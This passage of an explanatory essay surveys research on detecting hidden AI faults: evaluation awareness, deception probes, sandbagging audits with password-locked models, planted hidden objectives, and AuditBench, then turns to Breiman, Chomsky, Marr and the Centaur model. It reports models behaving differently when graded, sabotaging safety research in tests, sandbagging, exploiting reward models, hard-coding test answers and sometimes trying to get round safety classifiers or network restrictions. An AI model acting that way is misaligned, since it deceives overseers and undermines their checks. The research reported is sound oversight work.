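Anthropic did run such a test on Mythos 5, using programming tasks from training. When researchers suppressed the model's awareness of a grader, it less often announced that it had followed instructions or drew attention to its own good conduct. The quality of its code did not seem to change much. Awareness of a grader was also much less common in real use. So some of the model's behaviour in training was for the grader's benefit, although the behaviour the researchers identified was mainly stylistic.

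### Studies of open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect the internals of Anthropic's models, but they can study models with downloadable weights. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six of these, with between 7 and 49 billion weights. They built a probe from sixteen pairs of sentences such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", then tested whether it could distinguish real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark. In every model, the probe did so with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to the benchmark contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the probe's score barely predicted which answers did.

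Heidari and colleagues also had copies of two of the models saved at different stages of training. The distinction between tests and real conversations was already present after the first stage, when the models had only learned to predict text, which makes sense because text from the web contains plenty of exam questions. The distinction became clearer when developers trained the models to follow instructions. Because it appears before safety training, developers can't prevent the awareness simply by changing that training.

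These results may partly reflect the format of the questions rather than any recognition of being tested. Nayan and colleagues checked this across 37 open models. With ordinary tests and real conversations, 24 models beat chance at telling the two apart, and the best had an AUC of 0.714. The researchers then used prompts in which some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual chat. The best AUC fell to 0.622, and several models that had seemed good at recognising tests did no better than guessing. These models had used format as a shortcut, like the X-ray network that recognised hospitals.

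Nayan and colleagues also found that different measures of awareness seldom agreed. Only one of the fifteen correlations between them was statistically significant. A model might be good at spotting tests but hardly change its behaviour, or the reverse. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) report a similar mismatch in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*. Their probes could distinguish awareness of being scored from five other internal states, such as perceived risk. But when they steered two mid-sized models towards this awareness, the answers became more casual rather than more exam-like. If steering can have the opposite of its expected effect, using it to suppress this awareness may not show how a model would behave if it believed the situation was real.

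The hardest problem is checking whether any tool correctly detects awareness that a model doesn't state, because nobody knows what the model recognised on a particular occasion. Donnelly and colleagues tried to solve this by training an open model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and to leave any such belief out of its written reasoning. On one set of harmful requests, the model added the symbol to 5 per cent of its answers, and to 94 per cent when it was told in the prompt that this was a test. The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model produced it. None of the ten probes or two newer kinds of tool they used reliably beat chance.

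The result may understate how well the tools work, because the researchers built them on the original model and the extra training may have moved the signal. The symbol may also be an imperfect record of what the model recognised. But this was meant to be an easy case, with fairly obvious tests. The experiment also shows that training can remove most statements of awareness while the model still acts on that awareness, so a developer who trains a model to stop mentioning tests may only hide the problem.

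### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. Donnelly and colleagues cite studies with mixed results. In some, adding or removing a model's thoughts about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. In another, doing the same to open models had at most small effects on their answers.

Nayan and colleagues measured how telling 35 models about their situation affected their responses to harmful requests. The models complied with 18.0 per cent of the requests when the prompt added nothing, 13.2 per cent when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2 per cent when told that the situation was real. Both statements made the models more cautious. A statement in the prompt is different from a model's own suspicion, but this result counts against the simple view that models are careful only when they expect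 a check.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that awareness of being tested has a modest effect. Suppressing it often made the models somewhat more compliant with harmful requests, but did not reveal a model secretly pursuing goals of its own. This is reassuring about ordinary carelessness but is weaker evidence against a hidden objective, because suppression might leave a model with enough awareness to keep hiding one. If so, passing the test in the Bayesian example would still leave the chance of a hidden objective close to 5 per cent.

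Tests still catch bad behaviour in models that often recognise they are being tested. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" when it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. It said recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had left it less certain.

### More realistic tests

If models behave differently because a test looks artificial, one behavioural remedy is to make it look real. Anthropic recommended this after its first suppression experiments. The company already filtered out some implausible scenarios, which lowered Sonnet 4.5's awareness scores. For Mythos 5, it also based some tests on real programming sessions, which raised less suspicion than invented scenarios. Probes could hardly distinguish these tests from real work, but descriptions of activations and the model's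 own ratings still could.

The UK institute used new methods to make its tests of Opus 5 more realistic. In one test, the model received a record in which it had already begun to sabotage safety research, and the testers checked whether it would continue. It mentioned that it might be in a test in 2.8 per cent of cases and actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482. Mythos 5 had continued in 13.6 per cent, so the test could detect such behaviour.

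But when the institute asked models to tell real data from an imitation of the same data, Opus 5 chose correctly 95 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. Testers therefore have to keep improving their imitations as models get better. The institute concluded that it could not be confident good results in its tests represented behaviour in real use.

Some situations look suspicious however carefully testers build them. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, a shopping agent receives a request to buy weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic points out that a real request of this kind might also make the model suspect a test. If it would, the test is still a fair guide to how the model would behave in the real event, but otherwise the suspicion makes the test misleading. Anthropic has no records of comparably dangerous real situations with which to check.

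Even if evidence from a model's internals cannot prove the model safe, testers can use it to find the scenarios that the model is least likely to recognise as tests. Keeping only those scenarios would weaken the testing, though, because they tend to be the most ordinary ones, which give a dangerous model little reason to misbehave.

### Evidence from actual use

Monitoring real use avoids the difficulty of imitating it, and models only rarely seem to suspect that real use is a test. Anthropic's staff used early versions of Sonnet 4.5 for everyday programming while another model checked about a tenth of their actions. The company found no more concerning behaviour than with earlier models. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 occasionally tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately. Together these attempts occurred in fewer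 than 0.01 per cent of the outputs the company monitored, and the model seemed to be trying to finish its task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

Such a record is good evidence about everyday work, but much weaker evidence about whether a model would wait for an important opportunity, such as a chance to tamper with the training of its successor. Suppose a company's records contain a million ordinary tasks and ten real opportunities of that kind, and the model behaved well in all of them. Only the ten opportunities test whether the model would take one. A model that took each opportunity with probability 0.26 would still decline all ten about 5% of the time, because (1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. The record is therefore compatible with a model that would take about one such opportunity in four.

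## Experiments that compare evidence from inside with evidence from behaviour

A model's clean record over ten opportunities still leaves considerable doubt, and evidence from its internals would be especially useful in that case. Researchers can test whether such evidence adds anything by setting a task with a known answer, such as predicting a model's mistakes or finding a fault that someone has planted in it, and comparing the results with and without access to the internals.

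### Predicting which rule a model has learned

The data from the made-up hospital fitted both a shadow rule and a scanner rule. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, deliberately created the same situation with strings of brackets. Each model reads a string and answers true or false. Under the counting rule, the answer is true if the string has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Under the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also come after the opening bracket it pairs with. The string "(())" passes both rules and "(()" fails both. The training data contained only strings like these, for which the two rules give the same answer. The string "())(" passes the counting rule because it has two brackets of each kind, but fails the nesting rule because they are in the wrong order.

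Li and colleagues trained 270 models with between 53,000 and 153,000 weights, varying the number of layers, other training settings and the random seed. Every model got at least 99 per cent of held-out strings right. On 1,000 strings for which the rules give different answers, 66 models followed the counting rule every time, 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90 per cent of the time, and the others fell in between.

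The researchers then tried to predict these differences from the models' attention on the familiar kind of string alone. Attention is how strongly a model draws on each earlier position when it reaches the end of the string. In some models, an attention head distinguished positions by whether the string up to that point had more closing brackets than opening ones. Only the nesting rule needs that information, so the researchers expected these models to follow it. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule. But only 68 per cent of the models that mostly followed the rule had such a head.

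The next test was to make predictions about models that had played no part in fitting the predictor. The figures are AUCs for telling models that follow the nesting rule from those that don't:

| Basis for the prediction | Familiar training settings | Unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

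A developer who had already trained many similar models could therefore do better by ignoring the internals and looking up the settings. The internals helped when the settings were new, and in that case the settings alone did little better than chance. A company with a new large model is closer to this second situation, but it would not have hundreds of comparable models from which to learn what a pattern of attention predicts.

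### Patterns that predict behaviour without causing it

Li and colleagues expected the heads that track nesting to help the models apply the nesting rule. They tested this by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier positions, which erases the pattern. They classified the heads by their behaviour on the new strings and found two types. Models followed the nesting rule less often without the first type, as expected, but more often without the second. Yet among unaltered models, those with the second type of head were more likely to follow the rule.

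Similarly, a fever predicts an infection but doesn't cause it, and may even help to fight it. Li and colleagues suggest that the puzzling heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. The second explanation has some support, because when the researchers instead classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, erasing the pattern tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types.

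They found a milder version of the effect in 79 language models that turn statements into questions. To turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into a question, a model has to move "does" to the front, but a model that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb will move "doesn't". The presence of an attention head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary in familiar sentences predicted which rule a model would follow, with an AUC of 0.76, but erasing that head's pattern changed almost nothing.

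These results are a problem for researchers who treat causal interventions as the final test of an explanation. Erasing the attention patterns in the bracket models lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but it had large effects on the new ones. Anyone who ran the intervention only on ordinary test data would have concluded that attention hardly mattered. Lee and colleagues describe a related failure in a language model, where a feature that controlled refusals in chat did not carry over to ordinary web text.

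Li and colleagues also knew both candidate rules in advance. A tester who knew them too could simply give each model a few strings such as "())(", which is how the researchers checked their own predictions. The general attention statistics didn't depend on knowing the nesting rule, but the researchers still had to train the predictor on models whose behaviour on such strings they knew.

### Predicting which answers will be wrong

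In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether each answer from a much larger model, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, was right. They used five tasks, including some whose mechanisms earlier research had identified.

One task asks whether an item's price lies between two limits, for example whether $7 is between $5 and $10. The model works out separately whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one, and researchers know where in the activations it keeps these results. Now suppose a question uses lira instead of dollars. Huang and colleagues copy one of these results from the new question into the model's runs on several questions that it already answers correctly. They then count how often the output is what the mechanism predicts:

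score = patched runs with the expected output / all patched runs

A high score suggests that the model processed the new question in the usual way, so its answer is probably right. The researchers call this counterfactual simulation. They compared it with the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it gave to its own words, and with an ordinary probe trained to recognise right answers. The table gives AUCs for some of the altered questions, using the best version of the confidence score:

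| Task and change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Choosing the right name, new language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, new worked examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following instructions, greater length | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes tested, and its average AUC was 13.84 per cent higher than earlier methods achieved. It had no consistent advantage on unaltered questions, where the ordinary probe was better at predicting mistakes about prices, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.91, and confidence was slightly better for the exam questions.

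This is good evidence that a known mechanism can help predict failures under new conditions. But the method depends on knowing the mechanism. The exam questions ranged from abstract algebra to international law, and researchers knew only the part of the model's mechanism that is common to all multiple-choice questions. The method also runs the model many times for each prediction. A tester could use the same computing power to ask each question in several wordings and check whether the answers agree, but the baselines did not include that.

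Unlike Li and colleagues, Huang and colleagues found that features with a causal role gave the best predictions. The results are compatible because the two teams predicted different things. Li's team predicted which rule a whole model had learned, and a side effect is enough to predict the rule if the two usually occur together. Huang's team predicted whether one model would get a particular answer right, which depends more directly on whether the usual mechanism worked that time.

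### A competition on mathematical reasoning

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition, announced in July 2026, that sets a similar task with much stronger models. Entrants receive an olympiad problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem, such as new numbers. They must predict whether the model will fail most of the changed versions. The organisers write each solution as a short program, so they can produce as many versions as they like and calculate the right answers. In one geometry problem, the program works for triangles with many different side lengths.

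The final test uses 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models, which gives about 240 predictions. Entrants may use weights, activations, output probabilities or any other statistics, so a method that ignores the internals can win. The organisers tried two simple methods on a model with 8 billion weights before the competition began. A probe predicted correctly 58 per cent of the time and a classifier based on signs of the model's confidence while it reasoned did so 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These results varied between parts of the data by about 8 and 10 percentage points respectively, so the probe could still turn out to be more accurate. The organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026.

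### Estimating rare outputs from the weights

Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures by extending a trend in the model's output probabilities. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, hopes to estimate the chance of a failure from the model itself, even if no failure appears in a test. In 2024 its researchers Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested two ways of doing this against ordinary random sampling. The task was to estimate how often small language models would produce certain very rare words on inputs from a precisely defined mix.

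The first approach, importance sampling, uses the weights to search for inputs that are likely to produce the rare word, then corrects for having looked for them. If P(x) is the share of input x in the original mix and R(x) its share in the search, the estimate is the average over the search of

(P(x) / R(x)) × F(x)

where F(x) is 1 if the model produces the rare word and 0 otherwise. Suppose 2 per cent of the inputs in the search produce the word, and each of these is 1,000 times as common in the search as in the original mix. The estimated probability is then 0.02/1,000, or one in 50,000.

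The other approach extrapolates from ordinary inputs. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and in these experiments it picked the word with the highest one. Suppose the gap between the highest score and the rare word's score averages 10 points, with a standard deviation of 2. The model would pick the rare word only if the gap shrank by five standard deviations. If the gap follows a normal distribution, this happens about three times in ten million, so a tester drawing inputs at random would need about 3.5 million of them on average to see it once.

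Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation. Importance sampling requires access to the weights but not an understanding of what they do. Like the method of Jones and colleagues, it can miss a behaviour that only one phrase triggers. Extrapolation doesn't have to find the phrase, but it relies on an assumption about the shape of the distribution far from the observed cases. Neither approach can yet give a hospital or a chatbot company a reliable failure rate, because calculating P(x) requires an exact description of the inputs, which nobody has for the messages real people send.

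### Four teams and a planted objective

Failures are easier to predict when they have already been defined, but an auditor may have to find a fault without knowing what kind to look for. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a contest to test whether people could do this, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. Reward models have biases, and the researchers trained a language model to exploit them and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know about this objective then investigated the model.

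Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. The contest cannot separate the effect of having the weights from the effect of having the data, though its result is often used as evidence for examining internals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data. Measuring what the internals contributed would require a team with the weights but not the data.

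Later research with AI agents as the auditors comes closer to this. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave agents English descriptions of the planted model's activations. These agents found the root cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents with other tools, and could succeed without any of the data that had caused it. The descriptions often got details wrong, such as naming a particular king when the text mentioned only his dynasty. But the general theme was usually right, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

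That is some of the best evidence so far that examining a model's internals can reveal a fault when the training data is unavailable. It comes from a single planted objective, which Anthropic's researchers also used in earlier studies. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a similar model with *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so other groups can now test their own tools on it.

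### Models that hide their abilities

Sandbagging means deliberately scoring below one's ability on a test. It could lead a developer to release a model without realising that it can, for example, help with a cyberattack. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set up a contest to see whether auditors could detect it. A red team prepared five models. It trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to imitate a weaker model unless the input contained a hidden password. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits that might look suspicious. A blue team then estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. It had 160 person-hours for the first phase, and another 80 for a second phase in which it could also train the models:

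| Model | What the red team had done | Blue team's estimate, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

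The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Random guessing might have been more accurate. The team may also have exaggerated its probability estimates, because it could win only by giving every sandbagger a probability of at least 90 per cent and every harmless model at most 50 per cent.

Behavioural methods caused most of the team's errors in the first phase. The team read transcripts, with help from AI tools, and tried many different prompts to see whether any raised a model's scores. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because it had learned to copy the mistakes of a real, weaker model. The team found Yew's mistakes suspicious because they thought it was a large model and expected it to do better. Prompts raised the scores of harmless models about as much as those of sandbagging models, though an increase of 8 percentage points on the hacking tasks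 led the team to suspect Oak.

Probes for deception correctly gave Cedar high scores on many tasks. The team noticed but did not trust the probes enough to act on them. In the second phase, the team trained every model except Yew, which it had no time for, on a single correct solution to a test question. Cedar's performance then rose sharply on one task after another, which exposed it.

The team also ran out of time to try this training on hacking tasks. When the researchers did so after the contest, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, which would probably have given it away. They also tried several other methods once they knew the answers:

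- **Probes trained specifically on sandbagging** did about as well as the deception probes. They gave Cedar high scores on some tasks and missed Oak.
- **Adding random noise to the weights** sometimes raised a sandbagger's score, but it often raised scores on tasks where models were not sandbagging too.
- **Sparse autoencoders** found features related to errors, hedging and refusal in both sandbaggers. But the most active feature in the original, unaltered model concerned refusing unethical requests, which could have led the team to accuse it.

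Success with hindsight is much weaker evidence than success in the contest, because researchers who know the answer can tell which of many suspicious signs to take seriously. Even the deception probes had an advantage they might lack elsewhere, because under the rules the red team could train its models to evade behavioural checks but not tools that read the internals.

The most successful method was further training, which used the model's weights without interpreting them. It worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it, because models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to establish whether it was sandbagging, since its score after training is informative either way. But the training requires a correct solution to copy, and it may work less well on a model that sandbags for its own reasons.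 Training Oak on other kinds of task barely changed its performance on the hacking tasks.

### How often deception probes are wrong

The blue team based its probes on a method that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research had published earlier in 2025. In their tests, the probe detected between 95 and 99 per cent of deceptive responses when its threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses.

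A probe would be less useful in practice than these figures suggest. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers and one in 10,000 is deceptive, making 100 in total. A probe that catches 95 of them would also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. A company could still use the probe to choose which conversations to examine more closely, but it could not treat an alarm as proof of deception.

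The rates also depend on what the model is writing about and how it writes. Taylor and colleagues found that double negatives and repeated multiple-choice options set off the probes. The red team had expected this when it trained Baobab and Oak to produce them. The blue team could see this happening but had no clean way to correct for it. Maple, which was harmless, scored highly compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set. The probes scored Oak no higher when it was sandbagging than when the password had unlocked its full ability.

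Taylor and colleagues did not calculate error rates for their own probes, because two games with five models each are too few. But their results show that a false-alarm rate measured on ordinary chat may not hold for exam answers or code. Gupta and colleagues found the same weakness in probes that mistook sarcasm and acting for deception.

### A benchmark of auditing tools

A contest between human teams is hard to repeat because the participants learn the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate 56 models with planted behaviours. The 14 behaviours included flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers planted each behaviour in four versions of Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, by training two on conversations that showed the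 behaviour and two on documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a stronger method on one version of each pair.

The agent could always talk to the model, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool:

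| Agent's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, helper writes the openings | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages, helper sets up the conversations | 53.2% |
| Model continues an answer that the helper begins | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all behavioural, and each used a second language model to generate many varied inputs. On models with the weaker training against confessing, tools that read or changed the internals raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent if the models had been trained on documents, but made little difference if they had been trained on conversations. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on average.

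Some individual cases were more encouraging. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. When testing one version of these models, the agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone. It succeeded 8 times with a sparse autoencoder and 14 times with a tool that describes activations in words. With two of the behavioural tools that used a helper, it succeeded 15 times.

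The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the internal tools. The sparse autoencoder and the tool that describes activations worked from 50 general questions, whereas the behavioural tools could generate inputs on any topic the agent suggested. A behaviour that appears only in discussions of legislation may barely affect the activations for a general question. The agent also made poor use of good evidence. In models that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected answers, the autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, but the agent then asked vague questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Steering towards honesty did harm because it made models confess to faults they did not have.

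The behavioural tools may have benefited from traces of the training data too. The best one asks a model to continue raw text, and it worked especially well on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. Among those with the weaker training against confessing, it found the behaviour in 86.6 per cent of attempts. In another case, models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When asked to write a user's message, they invented users who claimed to work there, which led the agent to the right answer. Bad behaviour that did not come from such distinctive training data might be harder to detect.

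### Planted faults and natural ones

Planting a fault is the only practical way to know the right answer in advance, but it may make the fault easier to find. Most of these models acquired the behaviour through brief extra training on narrow material. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that such training changes the weights mainly in a few directions, so an auditor with the original model can isolate the change by comparing the two. A fault that develops gradually throughout training might be much more spread out, and there may be no clean earlier version to compare the model with. Sheshadri and colleagues give the same warning about AuditBench.

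Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Cedar had directly learned to sandbag, so it never needed to reason about when to do it. A model that had to work out its own strategy might reveal it in its written reasoning, at least for now.

The models and the auditors are also weaker than the best available in late 2026. A better agent might learn much more from the clues that Claude Haiku 4.5 missed. This could help the internal tools more than the behavioural ones, because the internal tools' output is harder to interpret. But a more capable model might also be better at hiding a fault. AuditBench is a reason for caution in predicting either effect, because a tool's value changed so much between versions of one model that differed only in their extra training.

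A few cases involve faults that nobody planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had inferred from slight hints that the user's first language was Russian. In one conversation the user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. The descriptions led them to search the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers. Examining the internals helped to find the cause, but the fault first appeared in the model's replies, and a direct search of the training data for mismatched languages might have found the same mistake.

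## Understanding as the goal rather than a means to safety

Anthropic's researchers traced the cause of the stray Russian answers so they could stop them. Many scientists would want such an explanation even if nothing needed fixing, because they see the purpose of research as finding out how things work. They may want to understand the network itself or the thing it predicts, such as a disease or a language, and explaining one doesn't necessarily explain the other.

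### Breiman's two cultures

In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman described a similar disagreement in his field, before neural networks became dominant. He pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs x, such as a patient's age and blood tests, into an outcome y, such as survival. Statisticians want to predict y for new cases and to learn how nature gets from x to y.

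By Breiman's estimate, 98 per cent of statisticians belonged to a "data modeling" culture. They began by assuming what kind of process was inside the box, for example

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ + random noise

They then estimated the numbers b₀ to bₖ from data and treated them as facts about nature. The other 2 per cent made no such assumption and looked for any procedure, including neural networks, that predicted well on held-out data.

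Breiman, who had spent thirteen years as a consultant, sided with the minority. He objected that conclusions from an assumed model are about the model, and may be wrong about nature if the model imitates it poorly. Several models can also fit the data equally well but differ in which variables matter. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting formulas usually have almost the same error. Breiman once trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data and got 32 different solutions with about equal test error. Rudin later argued that when many models perform about equally well, one of them is probably simple.

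But Breiman still valued understanding. His advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why". He illustrated this with 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that everyone survives would be wrong for 20.6 per cent of the patients. Logistic regression was wrong for 17.4 per cent and seemed to show that the 7th and 11th of 19 measurements mattered most. Yet a model that used only those two was wrong for 22.9 per cent, which is worse than predicting that everyone survives.

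A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, was wrong for only 12.3 per cent of the patients. To find out which measurements it relied on, Breiman shuffled one at a time among the patients and checked how much the errors increased. The 12th and 17th measurements stood out, and using either one alone gave an error rate of 14.3 per cent. They were so closely related that each could replace the other, which explained why an earlier analysis had failed to pick out either consistently.

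So the less readable model gave better information about the disease, and Breiman obtained it by changing the inputs rather than reading the trees. The example is suggestive at best, because it includes only 32 deaths. The measurements it identifies also predict death but may be side effects of the disease rather than causes.

### Chomsky's complaint and Norvig's reply

The linguist Noam Chomsky thinks prediction is the wrong aim. At a 2011 MIT symposium, he said that statistical research on language had adopted a new notion of success that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". He has compared observing without looking for underlying principles to collecting butterflies.

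The computer scientist Peter Norvig replied in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He agrees that engineering success is not the only goal of science, but considers it evidence that a model has got something right. He also denies that this notion of success is new. When he looked through recent issues of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes, he judged that all the work was more about describing the world accurately than providing insight, though he admits he may be biased.

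Norvig also answers an argument Chomsky made in 1957. Neither "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse had ever occurred in English, but only the first is grammatical. Chomsky took this as evidence that we can learn little about grammar from probability. In 2001 a statistical model trained on newspapers rated the first sentence 200,000 times as probable as the second. So statistical models can make the distinction, but the number doesn't explain why the first sentence is grammatical.

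Simple explanations can also be wrong. Norvig tested the spelling rule "I before E except after C" on a trillion words. "I before E" alone was right 79 per cent of the time, and adding "except after C" lowered this to 75 per cent, because of words like "science" and "society". A long table of letter frequencies would do much better, but he concedes it would give little insight into spelling.

His best example concerns the justices of the US Supreme Court, who all shake hands with each other when they meet. For n justices the number of handshakes is

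h = n(n − 1)/2

A table that lists 0, 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28 and 36 handshakes for zero to nine justices gives the same answers as the formula. Norvig regards the two as the same theory for a court of up to nine, but he grants that the formula is more useful if Congress adds a tenth justice. The formula then gives 45, while the table has no entry, just as Block's conversation machine has no reply after the first hour. This helps Chomsky's side more than Norvig intended, because even someone who cares only about prediction has a reason to want a formula that still works in cases nobody has listed.

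### The level of explanation that is missing

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr argued that a system which processes information needs explaining at three levels. One of his examples was a cash register:

| Level | What it explains | Cash register |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What the system computes, and why | It adds prices, because the total should not depend on the order of the items |
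| Algorithmic | How it represents information, and the steps it follows | It stores decimal digits, adds the last column first and carries |
| Physical | What carries out the steps | Gears or transistors |

Developers know a trained network's physical level completely, since they can print every weight. They know little about the algorithmic level, because the training method explains how the network got its weights, not the steps it now follows. They know only part of the computational level, because knowing which answers they rewarded doesn't tell them which function the network computes. The bracket models that Li and colleagues trained all had the same goal but computed different functions on unfamiliar strings.

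Researchers have filled the gap for some very small networks. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied one that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. This is like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. They found that the network turned each number into angles and combined them using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

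where a and b are the two numbers and w sets the size of the angle. The researchers had known the task and all the weights from the beginning, and what they added was the algorithm. Another group soon found that networks with a slightly different design could learn a different algorithm for the same task, so the answers alone would not have revealed it.

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording doubt that this approach will work for large networks. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), they point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define and train a network that recognises objects. The trained network's millions of weights hold detailed knowledge about many kinds of object and may have no short description. They suggest that understanding such a network mainly means understanding its architecture, its goal and its learning rule. They recommend the same focus to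 neuroscientists, who might find the rules of learning and development much simpler than an adult brain.

Evolutionary theory offers that kind of understanding of animals. It explains why many species have eyes without describing how any particular eye works. But this kind of understanding leaves out what a user of an AI system may need to know. The hundred copies of BERT came from the same training code, but some relied on shortcuts much more than others, and reading the code would not show which ones.

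### What Centaur predicts

Psychologists usually build a separate model for each kind of task, with parts that stand for mental processes such as learning from rewards. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to predict behaviour across many tasks at once. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as plain text, including 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. In one experiment, people repeatedly chose between two slot machines and saw how many points they won.

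They then took a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion weights, left those weights unchanged, and added new ones amounting to 0.15 per cent of that number. They trained only the added weights, to predict each choice from the text before it, and called the result Centaur. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the choice that a person actually made, its average error over n choices is

−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

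Lower is better. The researchers tested Centaur on people whose choices they had kept out of training, and on new kinds of experiment:

| Test | Centaur | Unmodified Llama | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

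An error of 0.44 means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64 per cent to the choice the person made, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur beat those models in all but one of the experiments. When it played a slot-machine game by itself, it scored 54.1 points on average, close to the human average of 52.8.

Centaur's uncertainty about a choice also helped to predict how long people took to make it. An earlier version of the paper, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), reports that a statistical model based on that uncertainty accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in response times, compared with 38 per cent for the specialised models.

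### Why critics deny that Centaur explains the mind

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur relied on shortcuts. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and removed the instructions, leaving only the record of what each person saw and chose. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks, and did so again when they replaced the instructions with an order to always choose the letter J. When they removed everything except the sequence of keys pressed, it still beat the specialised models on two of the four.

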